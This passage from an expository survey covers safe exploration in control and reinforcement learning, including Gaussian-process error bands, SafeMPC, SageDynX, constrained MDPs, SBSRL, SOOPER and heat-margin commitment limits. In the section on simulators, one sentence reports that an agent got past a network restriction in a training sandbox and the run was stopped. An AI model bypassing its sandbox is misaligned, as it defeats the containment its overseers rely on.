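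Engineers know that there is no current at the dock and that the current changes by at most 0.2 metres per second from one metre to the next. In the worst case, it reaches 1 metre per second after 5 metres, so the robot can safely go almost that far. It swims to 4 metres and measures a current of 0.3 metres per second. In the worst case, the current now reaches 1 metre per second only at 7.5 metres, because 0.3 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 1. The robot swims on to 7 metres, measures 0.6 metres per second, and can then go almost as far as 9 metres.

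A better model enlarges the region from which the robot can certainly return, and measurements taken there improve the model further. The steps become shorter as the current gets stronger. At 8.5 metres the robot measures 0.8, which moves the limit by only half a metre, to 9.5. If the true current reaches 1 at 10 metres, the robot can keep getting closer to that point but never pass it.

### A prediction with an error band

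A single limit on how fast the current changes is a crude model. Many robotics researchers use a *Gaussian process* instead, which gives a prediction and a standard deviation at every point, including points where nobody has measured anything. It relies on a *kernel*, a formula for how strongly the values at two points are related. A common choice for points a distance d apart is

k = exp(−d²/(2ℓ²))

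where the length ℓ sets how quickly the relation fades. Suppose that before any measurement the current has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 everywhere. After one exact measurement y, the prediction at distance d is k y and its standard deviation is √(1 − k²).

With ℓ = 5 metres and a measured current of 0.3 at 4 metres, the prediction at 5 metres is 0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.20. At 6 metres it is 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.38, and at 14 metres the measurement hardly affects the prediction. The prediction plus two standard deviations stays below 1 up to about 5.8 metres, so the robot could go that far and measure again. For a robot with several states, the "point" is the combination of state and input, and the process predicts the next state or the error of a rough physical model.

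A safety proof needs a band that contains the true function everywhere, not just at one point. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models*, multiply the standard deviation by

m = B + √(ln det(I + K/σ²) + 2 ln(n/δ))

B is a known bound on how large and irregular the function can be, K contains the kernel values between all measured points, σ is the noise level and n is the number of states. With probability at least 1 − δ, the band contains the true dynamics at every point and after every update. With B = 1, two states and δ = 0.05, the multiplier is 3.7 before the first measurement. The multiplier grows as data arrive, but the standard deviations shrink near the data.

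The risk δ therefore covers the whole run, however long it lasts, whereas the boat's guarantee applied to each step separately. A robot that respects its limits for every model inside the band can fail only if the true dynamics lie outside the band.

### Two plans with the same first action

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) uses such a band to keep a safe way back for the robot. It assumes that engineers have a rough model, a small safe region and a backup controller that keeps the robot inside this region once it is there. For a self-driving car, the safe region might be the centre of the lane at low speed.

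At every step, the program SafeMPC makes two plans. The exploring plan leads towards states where the model is uncertain, and it may use approximate predictions. The return plan leads back to the safe region within a few steps and must stay within every limit for all models inside the band. Both plans begin with the same action, and the robot takes it only if the return plan passes this check. The robot then measures the result and plans again.

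If the program finds no new pair of plans, the robot follows the rest of its last return plan and then switches to the backup controller. The robot therefore always has a safe action, provided that it starts in the safe region and the band is correct. In the tunnel, the exploring plan might take the robot on to 15 metres, while the return plan turns it around after the first stroke.

Because the program cannot check every model, it encloses all possible next states in an ellipsoid, then uses a second ellipsoid to enclose every state reachable from the first, and so on to the end of the return plan. The ellipsoids can grow quickly. If each step multiplies the existing error by 1.5 and adds 0.05, the error is 0.41 after four steps and 0.66 after five. If the safe region extends 0.5 from its centre in each direction, a four-step return to the centre passes the safety check but a five-step return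 does not. Feedback in the return plan slows the growth because later inputs can correct earlier deviations.

Koller and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum, using a motor with limited torque to keep it from falling. The rough model underestimated the pendulum's mass and ignored friction, and 25 initial measurements came from running the backup controller. In one test, the program could place the pendulum in a new state before each of 300 measurements, as long as a safe return existed from there. With one-step returns, the pendulum stayed close to the safe region and the program soon stopped learning much. Four-step returns gave the best results, while five-step returns made the program too cautious at first.

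In the other test, the pendulum ran for 200 steps without resets. The program again learned most with four-step returns. Using a separate exploration plan greatly increased the information the program gathered, except with one-step returns. Both tests used a fixed multiplier of 2 instead of the theoretical value, which can be too conservative, so the safety theorem does not strictly cover them.

### Learning something from every attempt

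SafeMPC explores safely, but Koller and colleagues do not prove that it eventually learns enough. This is difficult to prove because a robot with an inaccurate model may miss the informative state it is aiming for. Prajapat and colleagues show that missing the target can be just as useful as reaching it, provided the model is uncertain enough about the target to begin with.

Suppose the robot plans ten steps to a target where the model's uncertainty, meaning its largest possible one-step error, is 0.06. Assume that there is no noise, that deviations neither grow nor shrink along the way, and that the uncertainty changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance. If the uncertainty is at most 0.01 all along the route, the robot ends up within 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 of the target, where the uncertainty is still at least 0.06 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01. Otherwise, it has already passed through an informative state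 on the way. In both cases, the robot collects at least one measurement where the uncertainty was 0.01 or more.

The general rule for the uncertainty ε_d that a target needs is

ε_d = ε_c + L_w (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) (ε_c + η)

Here ε_c is the smallest uncertainty that still makes a measurement useful, H the number of steps, L the growth of deviations per step, L_w the change in uncertainty per unit of distance, and η the largest disturbance. In the example, L = 1, L_w = 0.5 and η = 0.

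The robot chooses among plans that return it to the safe region. Prajapat and colleagues call a plan *pessimistically safe* if it respects all limits for every model still compatible with the data, and *optimistic* if it respects them, with a small margin ε, for at least one of those models. In the tunnel, after the measurement at 4 metres, a trip to 7 metres and back is pessimistically safe. A trip to 12 metres is only optimistic, because the current may or may not stay weak that far. More data add plans to the pessimistic set and remove plans from the optimistic one.

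In the basic version of the method, the robot always follows a pessimistically safe plan that would reach a sufficiently uncertain state under at least one compatible model. It then updates the model and repeats the process until no such plan is left. Under their assumptions, Prajapat and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the robot respects its limits throughout and stops after a finite number of rounds. At most, this number is the largest n for which

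n/(m² γ) ≤ C/ε_c²

where γ is the most information that n rounds could supply and C depends on the noise and the length of the plans. Apart from slow growth in m² γ, halving ε_c takes four times as many rounds.

The bound is finite but can be enormous. If deviations grow by 50% per step, reaching the same ε_d of 0.06 with ten-step plans requires an ε_c about ten times smaller, and so about 90 times as many rounds. With 31-step plans, the length used in the experiments, the factor is over two billion. Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge this exponential dependence on plan length, which disappears if the controller damps deviations.

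### Where the safe region stops growing

Noise keeps the pessimistic set from including every safe plan. A disturbance of size η makes ε_d positive even when ε_c is zero, so the margin ε cannot be arbitrarily small. Similarly, if the tunnel robot's current meter may be off by up to 0.05 in either direction, the robot has to turn back when the real current is somewhere between 0.9 and 1.

Some safe plans also remain out of reach because every gradual route to them passes through unsafe ones. A stunt motorcycle can stop before a ditch or clear it at 80 km/h, but at 40 km/h it lands in the ditch. A rider who increases the speed in small, safe steps never finds out that 80 works. Prajapat and colleagues therefore promise to find a safe plan only if it connects continuously, through other safe plans, to one already known to be safe.

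The robot may need to explore even less than that. In SageDynX, the full version of the method, the robot compares the highest reward any optimistic plan could earn with the reward guaranteed by the best pessimistically safe plan. Suppose these start at 100 and 60, and exploration moves them to 85 and 83. The gap is now 2, so with a tolerance of 3 the robot stops exploring, although it may know nothing about large parts of its surroundings. Prajapat and colleagues prove that, for rewards over a finite horizon, the final plan's reward is then within a fixed multiple of ε of the best plan's.

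SageDynX also saves time by avoiding most return trips. The robot always has a safe way back, but it usually plans again from wherever it took its last useful measurement.

### Does it pay to learn during the task?

Prajapat and colleagues compared two ways of learning without resets. In the two-stage version, the robot explored first and then pursued its goal with the learned model. With SageDynX, it learned during the task and explored only where the task seemed to require it. A third controller used the initial data and never learned. They ran all the tests in simulation and repeated them with ten random seeds.

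In one test, a drone with six state variables had to trace a heart shape inside a box while a constant wind disturbed it. The two-stage version explored for 500 steps, the length of one full lap of the heart. In another test, a car with four state variables followed an elliptical track, and the two-stage version explored for 1,000 steps. Prajapat and colleagues measured regret as the accumulated distance from a controller that knew the true dynamics. In both tests, SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of either alternative and broke no limits.

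This is evidence that learning during the task can be more efficient, but the factor of ten depends on the length of the first stage. A shorter exploration phase would probably have narrowed the gap, just as test length affects regret in the linear case. The comparison is not evidence that learning first is less safe. Exploration under the basic method has the same safety guarantee as SageDynX, since both rely on pessimistically safe plans.

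The theory requires a plan to be safe under every compatible model, but the simulations checked only a random sample. The program drew 15 models for the drone and the car, and 50 for a simulated pendulum, then looked for one sequence of inputs that was safe for all of them. The theory also requires tighter limits to allow for the models not drawn. Prajapat and colleagues omitted the tighter limits and adjusted the number of samples until the results were satisfactory. If a plan is dangerous under 5% of the plausible models, 15 independent samples have a 46% chance of missing the danger, and 50 samples have an 8% chance.

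Computing one sequence of inputs for the car took about 32 milliseconds on a laptop, roughly half of a simulated time step.

### Exploring first within one protected run

*Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (Lew, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) separates exploration from the task while keeping the robot running and protected. The robot first looks for a plan that reaches the goal safely under every plausible model, and follows it if one exists. Otherwise, it makes an informative trip that ends in its initial safe region, updates the model and looks again.

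Engineers do not have to decide in advance how long to explore. The robot learns only enough to reach the goal safely, so its route may be slower or less efficient than the one SageDynX would find. Lew and colleagues note that exploring and acting at the same time would perform better in principle, but that finding the best combination is computationally intractable.

Their model is a neural network trained beforehand on many variants of the robot, for example with different loads. During the run, only the weights in its last layer change:

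x(t+1) = h(x, u) + θᵀφ(x, u) + w(t)

The function h is a rough model, φ contains the features the network has learned, and θ contains the unknown weights. The predictions are nonlinear in the state but linear in θ, as in ordinary least squares, so the uncertainty set is easy to update.

Treating θ as constant also makes return plans less cautious. Suppose a thruster delivers between 0.9 and 1.1 times the commanded movement, and the robot is commanded to move forward by 1 and then back by 1. If the factor is the same both times, the robot ends where it started. If the calculation lets the factor change at each step, the predicted end position can be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2 relative to the start. Lew and colleagues criticise SafeMPC for this kind of caution. They avoid it by sampling many possible values of θ and simulating the whole plan with each one.

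The simulated robot floats in a plane and moves a load among obstacles. The combined mass was between 25 and 60 kilograms and was not given to the robot in advance. The permitted probability of failure for the whole run was 10%. One comparison method used the average model and headed straight for the goal, while another replaced the learned features with random waves. Each entry in the table summarizes 250 runs. A run counts as a success only if the robot avoided the obstacles, respected all other limits and reached the goal.

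| Method and noise level | Avoided obstacles | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Lew and colleagues, low noise | 97.6% | 93.2% |
| Average model, low noise | 39.6% | 19.6% |
| Random features, low noise | 84.0% | 59.6% |
| Lew and colleagues, high noise | 92.4% | 90.0% |
| Average model, high noise | 58.8% | 37.2% |
| Random features, high noise | 84.0% | 54.4% |

The robot usually needed two or three exploratory trips. The measured rate with high noise was exactly the required 90%, so the true rate could be a few points lower. The random features failed even with the same planning method and the same nominal guarantee, which makes them a useful warning. Lew and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to features that could not represent the real dynamics.

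### The test on a physical robot

Lew and colleagues also tested their method on hardware. The robot weighed about 16 kilograms and floated on a cushion of air above a granite table, which imitates weightlessness in two dimensions. Each of its eight gas thrusters produced at most 0.4 newtons. If the robot was moving at 0.2 metres per second, a single thruster would need about 8 seconds and 80 centimetres to stop it, so a mistake near an obstacle is hard to correct.

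In the run the paper describes in detail, the robot could not at first find a safe plan to the goal. It made a short trip with almost no thrust, which revealed the slight tilt of the table. Stronger thrust would have been unsafe because the robot's mass was still uncertain. The robot then made two trips with larger forces to learn its mass and related properties, and reached the goal without breaking a limit. A controller based on the average model hit obstacles. In two other experiments, the robot went on to a second destination without exploring again.

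Planning an exploratory trip took about five seconds on average, during which an ordinary controller held the robot in place. Some attempts never reached the goal because noisy measurements corrupted the model, the planner found no solution, or the gas tanks were too empty to supply the planned force. In these cases the robot kept exploring within its initial safe region. Lew and colleagues give no success rate for the hardware, so the experiments show that the method can work on a real robot but not how often it fails.

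### What has to be safe before the start

All three methods need an initial safe region and a controller that keeps the robot there despite uncertain dynamics. Koller and colleagues admit that these are difficult to find for general systems. In their simulation, they derived the region from the behaviour of the true pendulum, which would be unknown in a real application. Prajapat and colleagues suggest constructing it from sampled models near a resting state. They also assume that the robot can move between any two states in the region within a fixed time. SageDynX requires an accurate model in the initial region from the beginning.

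Standing still is an obvious safe state for a robot on a level table. A drone needs nearly the right thrust just to hover, so even identifying a safe region for it requires some knowledge of its weight and motors.

Smoothness is harder to check. Suppose the robot in the tunnel has measured the current without error at 4 and 5 metres. With the kernel used earlier, the two-standard-deviation band halfway between them is only about ±0.014 metres per second. If a side pipe sends a narrow jet through that gap, the true current there may be far outside the band. The calculation is correct for currents that vary over several metres, but the robot cannot detect a narrow jet from its data before it has taken measurements there.

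The dynamics also have to stay the same. In Prajapat and colleagues' method, as in Liu and Khosravi's, the set of possible models can only shrink, so it may no longer contain the correct model once the robot's tyres wear out. Lew and colleagues assume a constant load during a run and leave changing loads and emptying gas tanks to future work.

### Learning before the time runs out

Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates*, do without both a prior model and a backup controller. In exchange, they assume that engineers know a suitable control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. A safe controller has to satisfy

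dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α(h) falls to zero at the edge, so the robot has to slow its approach as it gets closer. Because the model is uncertain, the controller subtracts an error band from its prediction of dh/dt and checks whether the result still satisfies the condition. If no input passes this test, the robot explores until one does.

This works only if the controller learns fast enough. Suppose a boat is 2 metres from a quay and can never move faster than 4 metres per second, so it can't hit the quay for at least half a second. If 100 measurements are enough to find a safe input, the controller has to take at least 200 per second. Capone and colleagues prove that a high enough sampling rate always suffices under their assumptions, which include a known maximum speed and a known bound on how irregular the dynamics are. Their other evidence comes from simulations of a car's cruise control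 and a drone.

The most demanding assumption is that some input always satisfies the barrier condition with a margin, even if the controller has not found it yet. To guarantee this in the tunnel, the engineers would need to know where the current becomes too strong, which the robot was sent to find out. For a car approaching a wall, h has to be the distance to the wall minus the braking distance v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a the deceleration, so the engineers need a guaranteed minimum for a. If they assume 5 metres per second squared but ice reduces it to 2.5, the braking distance from 10 metres per second doubles from 10 metres to 20. Measuring faster would reveal the ice sooner but would not shorten the braking distance.

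## Simulated robots in deep reinforcement learning: safe after training or throughout it

A robot that always keeps a safe way back has to check its plans against every limit as it moves, which takes a lot of computation if the robot has many joints or steers by camera. *Deep reinforcement learning*, which trains neural networks by trial and error, can handle such robots, but it usually limits the average harm per attempt instead of forbidding harm. Many methods meet even this limit only at the end of training, after many attempts that exceeded it.

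### A limit on average harm

The attempts are *episodes*, runs of limited length after which the robot returns to a starting position. At each step the robot receives a reward r for progress and a cost c for harm. (This cost is separate from the control cost in LQR, which measured performance.) A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, is the problem of finding the controller π that maximises

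J_r(π) = the expected sum of r over an episode

subject to

J_c(π) = the expected sum of c over an episode ≤ d

where the designer chooses the limit d. The word "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and input.

Suppose a robot has to cross a room with hazardous patches on the floor. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, each step inside a patch has a cost of 1, and the limit d is 25. The robot may then spend an average of up to 25 steps per episode in the patches.

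Because a CMDP keeps reward and cost separate, the designer only has to decide how much harm is acceptable. If the designer instead subtracted 10 points from the reward for each collision, the robot might learn to collide whenever doing so earned it 11.

### Penalties that rise after the harm

The standard way to train for a CMDP is to maximise

J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

and to adjust the penalty λ after each batch of episodes:

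λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c − d))

In *Lagrangian training*, the penalty rises while the measured cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The constant η sets how fast the penalty changes.

Suppose the robot in the room only chooses its speed v, with an expected reward of 20v − v² and an expected cost of 5v. With no penalty (λ = 0), the best speed is 10 and the cost is 50, twice the limit of 25. With a penalty of λ per unit of cost, the best speed is 10 − 2.5λ, so the right penalty is 2, which lowers the speed to 5 and the cost to 25.

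The final controller looks fine, but the robot has to violate the limit during training to find it. With η = 0.01, each update removes an eighth of the excess cost, and it takes 25 updates to bring the excess below 1. If each update requires 30 episodes, the robot exceeds its limit in 750 episodes and spends about 5,800 more steps in the patches than the limit allows.

A larger η adjusts the penalty faster but can overshoot. At 0.08 the first update would reach the right penalty, while at 0.16 the cost would alternate between 50 and 0 forever. The rule adds up past errors, like the integral term in the PID controllers that ran Google's cooling units, and some researchers add the other two PID terms to steady it. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) combines such a controller with a safety budget that changes during training. The combination caused less harm per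 training step than every method it was compared with, but it has no safety proof.

### Safety Gym and what to count

In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots have to reach goals without touching hazards. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used two of these tasks to test a Lagrangian method and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to keep each update within the cost limit. Both methods learned to reach the goals but repeatedly broke the limit, especially early in training, and still broke it after their performance had settled. The method in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) did better, producing a final controller with no violations, though a few occurred at the start of training.

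*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a successor with more varied tasks. According to *SB-TRPO* (2025), costs in these tasks can come from touching or moving hazards, leaving a safe region or exceeding a speed limit. Researchers still use both versions, often alongside RWRL, a benchmark that imitates difficulties of real-world control. But the choice of benchmark favours one definition of safety. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Safety-Gymnasium is designed around expected total costs, which had to be converted for the paper's own method because it uses a threshold at each step.

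The *cost rate*, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps, is a better measure of harm during training than the cost of the final controller, which doesn't reflect that harm. If two methods both end with a cost of 20 per episode, but one has a cost rate of 0.022 and the other 0.06, over ten million steps the first causes 220,000 unsafe steps and the second 600,000.

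The cost rate does not show whether unsafe steps occur in a row. A robot that touches a hot plate for one step on 50 separate occasions may be unharmed, but touching it for 50 steps straight may melt its gripper. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) therefore also measures the expected longest run of consecutive unsafe steps.

A safety filter like the one on the boat can prevent many of these violations. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a filter doesn't have to make the final controller worse, as long as the filter is permissive enough. A filter that blocks too much can keep the robot from learning the task well.

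### One controller, several possible plants

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires every controller the robot runs during training to meet the limit on expected cost. Its method, SBSRL, learns a dynamics model with an error band, like the robots in the previous section. It then draws several plausible models from the same kind of distribution and tests each candidate controller in all of them.

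Suppose there are three sampled models and the limit on expected cost is 25. A fast route through the room has expected costs of 12, 18 and 31 in the three models. The average is about 20, but SBSRL rejects the route because its expected cost in the third model exceeds the limit. A slower route with expected costs of 9, 14 and 22 passes. The robot takes the slower route, and the new measurements narrow the error band. SBSRL then moves any part of a sampled model that lies outside the band to the band's nearest edge. If the fast route's expected cost in the third model is now 21, the robot may use that route in the next episode.

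The robot also has to learn enough from each episode. Many methods add a bonus for visiting uncertain states to the reward, but someone has to tune the size of the bonus. SBSRL instead requires the predicted uncertainty along the run to add up to at least a given amount. In each episode it looks for the controller with the highest expected reward under the best-estimate model, subject to

expected cost ≤ d − τ in every sampled model

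expected total uncertainty ≥ e

Here τ is a safety margin and e is the required amount of uncertainty. If e is 5 and the most rewarding safe controller reaches an uncertainty of 7, the robot uses that controller. Later the most rewarding safe controller may reach only 3, so the robot has to use a more informative one. When no safe controller reaches 5, exploration ends and SBSRL returns the safe controller with the highest expected reward.

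### What the proof requires

Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every controller used in training has an expected cost of at most d on the real plant. They also prove that exploration ends after a finite number of episodes and yields a controller close to the best one the robot can reach through gradual, safe changes.

The proof assumes Gaussian disturbances and a prior model with a known bound on its error. It also assumes that at least one controller meets the limit with a margin on every plant the prior allows. The robot therefore needs a safe controller before its first episode, although this controller can be slow or clumsy.

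The sampled models replace a search through infinitely many possible plants. This works if at least one sample is close to the real plant everywhere. If "close" means within ζ, the margin has to be

τ = ζ √n T² C/σ

where n is the number of states, T the length of an episode, C the highest cost per step and σ the standard deviation of the disturbance. For two states, 100 steps, C = 1 and σ = 0.1, a margin of 1 requires a sample within 0.000007 of the real plant. Twice as many steps would require it to be four times closer.

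Such a sample is extremely rare. For 95% confidence, the number of samples must be about

3 exp(n (B²/2 + φ))

where B is the bound on the prior model's error and exp(−φ) is the probability that a random error function, for one state variable, stays within ζ of zero everywhere. Even if that probability were 1%, which is very generous for such a small ζ, a plant with two states and B = 1 would need about 81,000 samples, and one with seven states about 10^16.

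Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their smaller experiments and five in the larger ones. They acknowledge that the bound can be large but report that far fewer samples are enough in practice. The theorem explains why sampling can work, but the evidence that five or 30 samples are enough comes from the experiments.

### Results in simulation and on a race car

In the smaller experiments, the controller had to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. The costs depended on the pendulum's speed and on the cart's distance from the centre. SBSRL stayed within the cost limit in every episode and reached near-optimal rewards. A version that checked the cost only in the best-estimate model broke the limit on both tasks.

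These tests did not follow the theory exactly. Instead of drawing whole models, the program drew each predicted transition separately, which is faster but not covered by the proof. It also enforced the limits through fixed penalties in its planning. In a separate comparison over five random seeds, Vignola and colleagues drew whole models from the prior, as the theory requires. They again observed no violations, and the final rewards were similar, at −190 compared with −185 for the pendulum and −275 in both cases for the cart. (Rewards closer to zero are better.)

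For larger robots, Vignola and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks. They describe this version as a heuristic without the guarantee. They tested it on five simulated tasks, including ones with a humanoid, a four-legged robot and a race car. They ran each test 25 times, using five random seeds for each of five sets of initial networks. SBSRL stayed within the limit throughout online training and earned higher rewards than the other safe method. MBPO, a standard method that learns a model but adds no caution, broke the limit in some tasks.

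The networks in these tests first trained on data recorded from a controller that may have been unsafe. The results exclude any harm done during the recording, so "safe throughout training" applies only to the second stage of training.

The hardware test used a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind a row of tyres. It received commands 60 times a second, and its motors and the tracking cameras had delays. A safe but mediocre controller first drove the car for 25,000 steps, about seven minutes, to provide data for the networks. SBSRL then learned on the car for 75 episodes, with three random seeds. It earned more reward than the initial controller and stayed within its cost limit. A version that applied the limit only to the networks' average prediction had higher costs during training.

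The cost in this test was the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the tyres, and the limit of 15 was set to allow minor contact. The result therefore shows that a real car can improve without hitting obstacles hard, but it does not show that the car can learn without touching them.

### Exploring first, but within the limit

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that separates exploration from the task. It starts from a set of controllers known to be safe. For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores the reward and chooses the safe controller expected to reveal most about the plant. As the model improves, the set of safe controllers grows. After those episodes, the method optimizes for the reward, still within the cost limit.

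This method learns a model first, with protected data collection, and its safety guarantee is similar to SBSRL's. The bound on the number of exploration episodes is very conservative, since doubling the episode length raises it at least 64-fold. In tests with a pendulum and a cart, ten episodes were enough to learn a useful model, and the robots committed no safety violations. Two less cautious methods earned higher rewards but were unsafe.

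Vignola and colleagues compared SBSRL on the pendulum with two versions of ActSafe, one with three episodes of pure exploration and the other with five. SBSRL approached the best reward sooner because it could pursue the reward while learning. As with SageDynX and its two-stage alternative, the separate exploration phase slowed learning but did not make it less safe.

When the robots had to steer by camera, ActSafe first collected 200,000 steps of data without any penalty for harm, because a neural network with random initial weights can't usefully predict what is dangerous. At the race car's 60 steps a second, this would take almost an hour. After this warm-up, ActSafe had far fewer violations than the other methods on Safety Gym tasks, though its reward was slightly lower than that of one of them. The warm-up made up less than 5% of the data, but on a physical robot the worst accidents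 could easily happen during it.

### Practice in a simulator, caution on the robot

A simulator can provide this early experience without physical harm, as it did for Meta's cooling controller. Developers also train language-model agents in a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment, and similarly assume that nothing the agent does there can affect the outside world. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got past a network restriction, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026).

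For robots, the main problem is that the simulator is inaccurate. A common remedy, *domain randomization*, trains the controller in many versions of the simulator, for example with different friction or weight. This method usually limits the average cost over these versions. Suppose a controller has a cost of 0 in half of them and 40 in the other half. The average of 20 is below a limit of 25, but a real robot that resembles the second half will exceed that limit.

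*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) adds an extra cost wherever the simulated versions predict different next states, much as MOPO lowers the reward where its model's predictions are uncertain. The resulting controllers met their cost limits on two physical robots without any prior training on them. The method needs a suitable weight for the extra cost and simulated versions varied enough to reveal where the simulator is wrong.

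Other methods keep learning on the real robot. SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), starts with a cautious controller from a simulator or recorded data. Before each new action, it adds the episode's cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the robot takes that action and then returns to the cautious controller. If the sum reaches the limit, the cautious controller takes over at once.

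For example, suppose the cost limit is 15 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 6. If the pessimistic estimate for the next action is 7, the total is 13 and the robot may take that action. If the estimate is 10, the total is 16, which is over the limit, so the cautious controller acts instead. This resembles the return plans in SafeMPC, except that the fallback only has to keep the expected cost low, not bring the robot back to a safe region.

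Between episodes, SOOPER trains the new controller inside its learned model. A simulated run ends as soon as the cautious controller would take over, and the final reward is a low estimate of the total reward the cautious controller would collect from there. The new controller therefore learns to avoid situations that require the cautious controller, but only when doing so increases total reward.

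Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a physical race car with the same kind of task. The car started with a controller trained in a physics simulator and then learned on the track. By the end it earned roughly twice the reward of the initial controller, and its measured cost stayed within the limit throughout, averaged over five random seeds. The method's guarantee holds only if the real car is within a known distance of the simulator and the initial controller is safe for every system within that distance.

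Another approach removes the hazards at the start of training. In *Understanding Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and its Application in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hu first trains a robot to perform its task in an environment without constraints, where it also learns a model of its own movements. The robot then uses this model to plan safe actions and trains a second controller to imitate them. A third stage combines the two controllers. Hu reports almost no violations, but the approach relies on the robot moving in much the same way when the hazards return. A wheeled robot can learn how it turns in a room without obstacles, but not what happens when it hits a tyre.

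### What an average permits

An expected-cost limit, unlike a hard limit, allows the robot to enter dangerous states as long as the average cost stays low enough. In the room with hazardous patches, one controller might spend 25 steps of every episode in them. Another might avoid them in 39 episodes out of 40 and spend all 1,000 steps of the remaining one inside a patch. Both have an expected cost of 25, so both satisfy the limit. Brunke and colleagues place such limits at the same weak safety level as simple penalties.

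Rare disasters are also hard to detect. If researchers estimate the second controller's cost from five episodes, there is an 88% chance that none of them includes a disaster and the estimate is zero. With 128 episodes, the number Wendl and colleagues normally used for each estimate in simulation, the chance falls to 4%.

A designer can make the requirement stricter by choosing a different cost. If the cost is 1 for an episode with any collision and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of a collision, and d = 0.01 limits that probability to 1%, which is a chance constraint on the whole episode. Setting d = 0 would require the probability of a collision to be zero. SBSRL's proof does not cover this case because it requires an initial controller whose expected cost is below d by a positive margin, and costs are never negative. Both Vignola and colleagues and Wendl and colleagues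 leave limits on individual states to future work.

The limit on average cost also assumes that damage from one episode does not carry over to the next. On the race track, someone can put the tyres back and return the car to the start, but if a collision breaks the car, there may be no further episodes to bring the average down.

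## A device with a limited heat margin: when no safe experiment is enough

In most of the earlier cases, a safe experiment took time or reduced performance, but the plant could go through another one afterwards. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) studies plants where every informative test may use up part of a safety margin that never recovers. Engineers may be unable to learn enough to operate such a plant well without risking damage, whether they learn a model first or learn while controlling.

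*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) points out that exploration guarantees usually assume a learner can get from any state to any other, and that most physical systems would break before such a learner had explored enough. The paper restricts exploration so that the system can still return to earlier states. A device whose heat margin never recovers cannot fully return to its earlier state after even the mildest test.

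### A device that may be worn

In Saligrama's main example, a controller sends a device one command per round. A command u(t) between 0 and U earns a reward of u(t), but it may also heat the device. The device starts with a heat margin d₀, and

d(t+1) = d(t) − θ u(t)²

The number θ describes wear. A healthy device has θ = 0 and never loses any margin, while a worn one has a known positive θ. The margin must not fall below zero. The controller cannot see the margin, but after each command it receives a reading

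y(t) = θ u(t) + noise

where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ.

Let U = 1, d₀ = 1 and σ = 1, let θ = 0.5 for a worn device, and let the run last T = 1,000 rounds. If the device is known to be healthy, the controller runs it at full power and earns 1,000. On a worn device, the squared commands must add up to at most d₀/θ = 2, so two full-power commands use up the whole margin (1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0).

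Heat grows with the square of the command, so for the same total heat, many small commands earn more than a few large ones. The best plan for a worn device is a constant command of √(2/1,000), or 0.045, which earns about 44.7 over the run. This plan is also safe for a healthy device, and robust control would choose it. On a healthy device, however, it earns about 955 less than the best plan for that device.

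The controller can try to earn more by adapting to the readings, but it has to be safe for both kinds of device. Saligrama usually limits the probability of any violation during the run to η = 1/T², which is one in a million here.

### Commitment

*Commitment* is the first action that leaves no safe continuation under at least one model that is still possible. While the squared commands sum to 2 or less, the controller can send zeros for the rest of the run, and even a worn device survives. The command that takes the sum above 2 is the commitment. Avoiding commitment means preserving recursive feasibility for the worn device.

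Committing would break the limit on a worn device, so the controller may commit on at most one worn device in a million. It therefore needs strong evidence that the device is healthy before it sends the committing command. If it sends three full-power commands in a row, the third reading may be informative, but by then a worn device has already exceeded its margin by half.

Data from a complete run can therefore be misleading. If a healthy device runs at full power for 1,000 rounds, the readings leave no real doubt that it is healthy. But all except the first two readings come from commands that the controller could not have justified when it gave them.

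### How much a safe test can reveal

*Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how well data distinguish one model from another. It is the logarithm of how many times more probable the data are under the first model than under the second, averaged over data the first model would produce. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. If both models make the same predictions, the divergence is zero. Data that are a million times more probable under one model than under the other provide ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 nats of evidence for it.

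For two Gaussian readings with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by m, the divergence is m²/(2σ²). A command u shifts the mean reading by θu on a worn device and by nothing on a healthy one, so it provides

θ²u²/(2σ²) nats

At full power this is 0.125 nats. The same command costs a worn device θu² of its margin. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives θ/(2σ²) nats per unit of margin, and u has cancelled out. Large and small commands therefore have the same exchange rate between information and margin. Since a worn device has only d₀ to spend, the controller can collect at most

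θd₀/(2σ²) = 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25 nats

before it commits. The length of the run doesn't appear in this formula.

### From missing evidence to lost reward

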